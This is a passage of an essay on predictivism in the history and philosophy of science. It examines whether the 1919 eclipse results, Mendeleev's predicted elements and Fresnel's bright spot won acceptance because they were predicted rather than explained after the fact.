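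Several later writers suspected that the astronomers had rejected the plates for disagreeing with Einstein's prediction. If so, the prediction was less likely to be refuted than Popper supposed when he made it his model of a risky one. Eddington was certainly convinced of the theory before he sailed. *Why was Relativity Accepted?* (Brush 1999) quotes the physicist Francis Everitt, who called the expeditions "a model of how not to do an experiment".

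The astronomers had another reason to distrust the plates. Davidson and Crommelin developed some of them on the night after the eclipse and noted that the focus had changed, probably because the sun had heated the telescope's mirror unevenly. They doubted that the plates would be much use before anyone had measured any bending. A change of focus can alter the scale of a photograph, which shifts each star by an amount that grows with its distance from the centre. Gravitational bending shrinks with distance from the sun, but separating the two effects requires sharp images. If the scale had not changed, the plates implied a bending of about 1.5 arcseconds. When the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured them by machine in 1979, the result was again about 1.5, with a wide margin of error.

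Mayo uses this episode to argue against the rule that evidence must not have been used to construct the hypothesis it supports. The astronomers used the same plates to arrive at the hypothesis of a distorted mirror and to support it, and she still considers the hypothesis well tested. Defenders of Newton also fitted hypotheses to the eclipse results, suggesting for example that gas around the sun had refracted the light. Those hypotheses failed for reasons other than having been fitted to the results. Gas dense enough to bend light that much should have slowed the comets that passed through it, and it had not.

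The philosopher Robert Hudson replied in 2003 that the eclipse case supports the rule. Much depends on whether the astronomers had grounds for rejecting the plates other than the figure the plates gave. The note made at Sobral shows that they did, but not that they would have rejected the plates if the figure had been 1.75.

Mayo begins her chapter on novelty with the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that when a prediction comes first, the theorist does not know the result, but the experimenter does know the theory. That knowledge can bias the experimenter against the theory as well as for it. Brush reports that the American astronomer Heber Curtis, who disliked relativity, found that one plate from the 1918 eclipse agreed very well with Einstein's prediction. He averaged it with another plate that showed no bending, and concluded that Einstein was wrong. Most American astronomers took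 a firm position only after William Campbell announced in 1923 that his team's plates from an eclipse in Australia confirmed Einstein's figure.

### Light bending against Mercury's orbit

The reception of general relativity allowed Brush to compare a predicted fact, the bending of starlight, with a known one, the drift of Mercury's orbit, since the theory explained both. Physicists often call any consequence of a theory a prediction. For example, they included Mercury among the theory's "three predictions". Brush therefore counted a statement as giving credit for novelty only if its author said or implied that the theory gained something because the prediction came before the observation.

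He found that in the first two or three years after the eclipse, most physicists who published an opinion treated the two results as equally strong evidence. In the technical literature after 1923, he found only one physicist, Richard Tolman, who said that the successes meant more because nobody had observed the effects beforehand. The astronomer Donald Menzel said much the same in 1929. Over the following decades, experts came to see Mercury's orbit as the stronger evidence, because the measurements were more accurate and the calculation tested a deeper part of the theory.

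Brush also suggests that light bending was at first the less secure evidence because it was new. Theorists had failed for decades to find a plausible Newtonian explanation of Mercury's drift, so they were unlikely to find a better explanation than Einstein's soon. Hardly anyone had thought about light bending before, so somebody might still explain it in another way. It was ten years before Robert Trumpler, who had worked on the Australian plates, could plausibly write that no other theory accounted for the measured values. In a later lecture, *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution*, Brush (2010) makes the general point that after a successful prediction we can't be sure that no other hypothesis would have made the same one.

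This gives known facts an advantage that does not depend on anybody's honesty. The advantage is only a sign that people have already looked for rival explanations, so it disappears once they have looked equally hard in both cases.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of novelty because the two sets of data also differed in quality, and Brush admits that this makes it not quite fair. A predictivist could say that a few rough plates counted for as much as Mercury's accurately measured orbit only because Einstein had predicted what they would show. Brush's evidence against this is that hardly anyone gave that reason in writing. He adds that use novelty can't have affected the theory's reception, because only Einstein and the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld knew that Mercury had helped Einstein choose his equations.

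The eclipse did matter in another way, because it made Einstein famous and forced physicists to consider a theory they might otherwise have ignored. Even those who rejected the theory had to admit that it had led to the discovery of an important fact. Brush concludes that the main advantage of successfully predicting a new fact, rather than explaining a known one, is favourable publicity.

### Mendeleev's missing elements

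Brush expected to find the same thing in chemistry, but did not. In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements in order of atomic weight and showed that similar chemical properties recur at intervals. He left gaps in his table where no known element fitted, and described the elements that should fill them. Chemists discovered three of these within seventeen years.

| | Gallium (1875) | Scandium (1879) | Germanium (1886) |
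|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight, predicted | 68 | 44 | 72 |
| Atomic weight, measured | 69.7 | 45.0 | 72.6 |
| Atomic volume, predicted | 11.5 | 15 | 13 |
| Atomic volume, measured | 11.8 | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| A prediction that failed | Would melt between 157 and 660 °C. It melts at 30 °C | Hydrogen sulphide would precipitate it. It does not | Would be very hard to melt. It melts at about 940 °C |

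The atomic volume is the atomic weight divided by the density. The failures in the table come from Scerri and Worrall's *Prediction and the Periodic Table* (2001), which examines Mendeleev's work in detail.

Mendeleev explained that one can estimate an element's properties by averaging those of its four neighbours in the table. His example was selenium, whose atomic weight chemists already knew to be about 79. Its neighbours are sulphur, arsenic, bromine and tellurium, and the average of their weights is

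(32 + 75 + 80 + 127.5) / 4 ≈ 78.6.

Mendeleev did not always follow this method. For gallium it gives 70.9, but he published a lower figure without saying why. Scerri and Worrall conclude that he was working tentatively within a loose framework, whereas physicists could derive the bending of light strictly from Einstein's equations. A later study, *How Mendeleev issued his predictions*, defends the view that he did work out his values from the table, using the known properties of nearby elements.

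Mendeleev's predicted atomic weights are less impressive than they look, because any element between zinc (about 65) and arsenic (about 75) had to have a weight in that range. If every weight in the range was equally likely, he had about one chance in three of coming as close to gallium's weight as he did. It was much more surprising that the elements existed and had roughly the densities and chemical behaviour he described. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, who discovered gallium, first measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev had predicted about 5.9 and suggested that the sample was impure. Lecoq purified the metal, measured again and got 5.9.

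According to *Mendeleev's predictions*, a study of his whole record, Mendeleev made eleven predictions besides the famous three, with more mixed results. People now seldom mention them. Near the end of his life he extended his table to elements lighter than hydrogen. One of these was "newtonium", a nonexistent element that he thought made up the ether. He noted that the ratios between the weights of neighbouring noble gases grew from 1.56 to 2.15 to 9.5 as the gases got lighter, guessed that the next would be 23.6, and so gave newtonium a weight of 0.17.

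### Did the predictions win acceptance?

Patrick Maher and Peter Lipton both used Mendeleev to support predictivism. On their account, chemists were unimpressed when he fitted the sixty-two known elements into a table, but became enthusiastic when two of the new elements he had predicted were discovered. Lipton wrote, "Sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions." The Royal Society awarded Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, before the third predicted element was discovered.

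Brush tested this in a 1996 study of chemistry journals and textbooks, mostly American and British, from 1871 to 1890. He concluded that the periodic law attracted little attention until chemists began to find the missing elements, and that many of them gave a predicted element more credit than a known one. This was the first case he had found in which scientists gave substantial extra weight to predictions. He thought Lipton had greatly exaggerated, though, because two predictions could outweigh sixty-two accommodations only if each prediction counted more than thirty-one times as much as an accommodation. Overall, Brush ranked the law's account of the known elements first among the chemists' reasons for accepting it, followed by its corrections to their atomic weights and then its predictions of new elements.

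Scerri and Worrall read the same record differently. They point out that the Royal Society gave the medal jointly to Mendeleev and the German chemist Lothar Meyer, who had published a very similar table but predicted no new elements. When the society explained the award, it praised the "marvellous regularity" among known elements and did not mention any new ones.

Scerri and Worrall also recount Brush's figures. Of the 244 textbooks he examined, 76 mentioned the periodic law, and 33 of those did not mention the successful predictions. Even among the textbooks from 1886 to 1890 that discussed the law, a quarter left the predictions out. A larger share of the journal articles that mentioned the law left them out, 132 out of 197. Scerri and Worrall think these omissions would be very strange if the predictions had been the strongest evidence.

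These counts give each side less support than it wants. Interest in the law rose after chemists discovered gallium, but it might have risen anyway as news of Mendeleev's work spread. On the other hand, three-quarters of the later textbooks that discussed the law included a handful of rare elements that few students would ever see. Textbook authors had to describe the known elements regardless, so the space they gave those elements is a poor measure of how much weight they gave them as evidence.

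Scerri and Worrall propose, as equally important evidence, facts that Mendeleev did not use to set any detail of his table. One is the atomic weight of beryllium. Many chemists thought it was about 14, which would have put beryllium in nitrogen's place in the table. Mendeleev said it was about 9. Later chemists confirmed this by measuring the density of beryllium chloride vapour, from which they could calculate the atomic weight without using the table.

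The other candidate is argon, which Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced in 1895. Its molecules weigh about 40 units. To find how many atoms each contains, Rayleigh and Ramsay used the speed of sound in the gas to calculate the ratio of its specific heats at constant pressure and constant volume. The ratio is 5/3 if all the heat goes into moving the molecules through space, and lower if some goes into making them spin. They got 1.66, so argon apparently consists of single atoms of weight 40, and the table had no gap for such an element. Mendeleev suggested that the gas was a form of nitrogen with three atoms to the molecule. Few accepted this, since the only reason to believe it was that it would save the table.

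Ramsay later proposed a new column for argon and its relatives, between fluorine's family and sodium's. The proposal could have failed, because each new gas needed an atomic weight that placed it between the right two elements without disturbing the old regularities. Ramsay also predicted another such gas with a weight of about 20, and in 1898 he and Morris Travers found neon. Mendeleev called the outcome a "glorious confirmation" of his law. Scerri and Worrall found no sign that chemists valued this outcome less than the earlier predictions.

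The argon case shows that chemists could take a known fact as strong support for the periodic law. It is weaker evidence of how the law came to be accepted, since most chemists had already accepted it by 1900.

Michael Akeroyd objected in *Prediction and the Periodic Table* (2003) that Scerri and Worrall rely too heavily on a speech at a medal ceremony. That seems fair, since a speaker honouring two men has reason not to dwell on what only one of them had done. But the medal was also the only evidence Maher and Lipton gave for a change in chemists' attitudes, so weakening it hurts their case too. Samuel Schindler, replying in 2008, agreed with Scerri and Worrall that the predictions deserved no special weight for being new in time, but denied that their own category, facts Mendeleev had not used, explains why chemists accepted the table.

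Akeroyd (2010), in *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev’s successful predictions*, adds that Lecoq de Boisbaudran and Per Teodor Cleve, who identified scandium with Mendeleev's missing element, had each thought such an element possible because of the long-known rule of "triads", groups of three similar elements in which the middle one has roughly the average weight of the other two. The average for aluminium and indium is about 71, close to gallium's 69.7. If the older rule already led chemists to expect an element there, finding it tested Mendeleev's law less severely.

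Pulkkinen (2018), in *The Value of Completeness*, doubts that either side should use the case. Mendeleev could predict new elements only because he had fitted in the known ones so carefully, including a row of the oxides they form, which guided his predictions. Because the predictions depended on accommodation, and chemists met the two together, it may not make sense to ask which of them won acceptance.

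### The bright spot

In 1817 the French Academy of Sciences offered a prize for the best study of diffraction, the spreading of light around obstacles, and in 1819 awarded it to Augustin Fresnel. He treated every point on a wave as a source of new waves, and calculated the brightness at any place by adding the waves that reach it. Photoniques (2019) lists the judges as Pierre-Simon Laplace, Jean-Baptiste Biot and Siméon Denis Poisson, who believed light consists of particles, and François Arago and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac, who favoured waves.

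Poisson worked out a consequence that Fresnel had not noticed. Light from a small source passes a round disc on all sides, and every point on the disc's edge is equally far from the centre of the shadow. The waves from the edge therefore reach the centre in step and reinforce one another, so the centre should be as bright as if the disc were not there. Arago tried the experiment with a disc two millimetres across and saw the bright spot.

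The bright spot was an unusually clean prediction. Fresnel can't have built his theory to produce a result he did not know it implied, and an opponent of the theory derived it. The spot was not strictly new, though. Physics World notes that two people had seen it a century earlier without understanding it. None of the judges seems to have remembered their reports, and it is hard to believe that the spot would have been weaker evidence if one of them had.

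According to a popular story, the spot converted the academy to the wave theory. In a 1989 study, Worrall found little support for this in the judges' report. The judges mentioned the spot only briefly and paid more attention to how accurately Fresnel's formulas gave the positions of the bright and dark bands at the edges of shadows, a kind of effect that physicists already knew. The Académie des Sciences, drawing on Worrall, now says that Poisson admired the mathematics but was not convinced that he should give up Newton's particles. Supporters of the particle theory remained active for years, and in 1838 Arago was still proposing a decisive experiment.

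The judges had to decide who had given the best account of diffraction, not which theory of light was true, so they could reward Fresnel's formulas without believing in his waves. Arago wrote the report for a panel that mostly disagreed with him, so he may also have had reason to say little about what the spot implied. Worrall's finding is good evidence that the spot did not cause a mass conversion to the wave theory, but weaker evidence about how much weight each judge privately gave it.

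### What the records leave out

Brush knew that published reasons may differ from private ones. He defended using published reasons because he wanted to know how whole communities came to accept a theory, and because textbooks pass accepted knowledge to the next generation. But authors seldom give reasons. In other historians' studies of how relativity was received in nine countries, he counted 137 people who had accepted it and 54 who remained opposed. The historians reported reasons for only 26 of the 137.

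The surviving private evidence often suggests that scientists accepted theories for reasons other than experimental results, whether predicted or already known. After the eclipse results arrived, Einstein told his student Ilse Rosenthal-Schneider that he had already known the theory was correct. Paul Dirac recalled that the experimental evidence first drew him to relativity, but that he believed it because of its beauty and would have kept it even if some observation had disagreed. People who think this way aren't weighing prediction against accommodation, so we can learn little about either from their acceptance of a theory.

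The cases are also a poor sample, because historians study them for their fame, which comes partly from a striking prediction that came true. Nobody has made a comparable study of how chemists reacted to newtonium. In his 2015 book *Making 20th Century Science*, Brush also examined quantum mechanics, the chromosome theory of heredity and natural selection. He found that scientists generally accepted theories for a combination of successful predictions and better explanations of old facts.

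Even a better sample would not show how scientists *should* reason. Physicists might all have given light bending extra credit only because successful predictions are dramatic, as Mill thought people did, or they might all have been wrong to give it none. Practice still has some relevance, because scientists who consistently ignored a good kind of evidence would probably have ended up with worse theories. The rarity of comments like Tolman's therefore counts somewhat against strong predictivism. It counts much less against the weak version, since experts who had examined the theory and the data closely had little need to treat a successful prediction as a sign of the theory's merits.

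Unlike a historian, an experimenter can give people the same result with different histories. In 2020 the psychologist Sarahanne Field and colleagues asked academics how far they trusted the findings of an imaginary study. Some read that the researchers had registered their hypotheses and plans in advance, and others did not. The team excluded 68% of the completed responses, mostly because participants had missed or misremembered the information about registration. The remaining 209 were too few to show whether registration affected trust.
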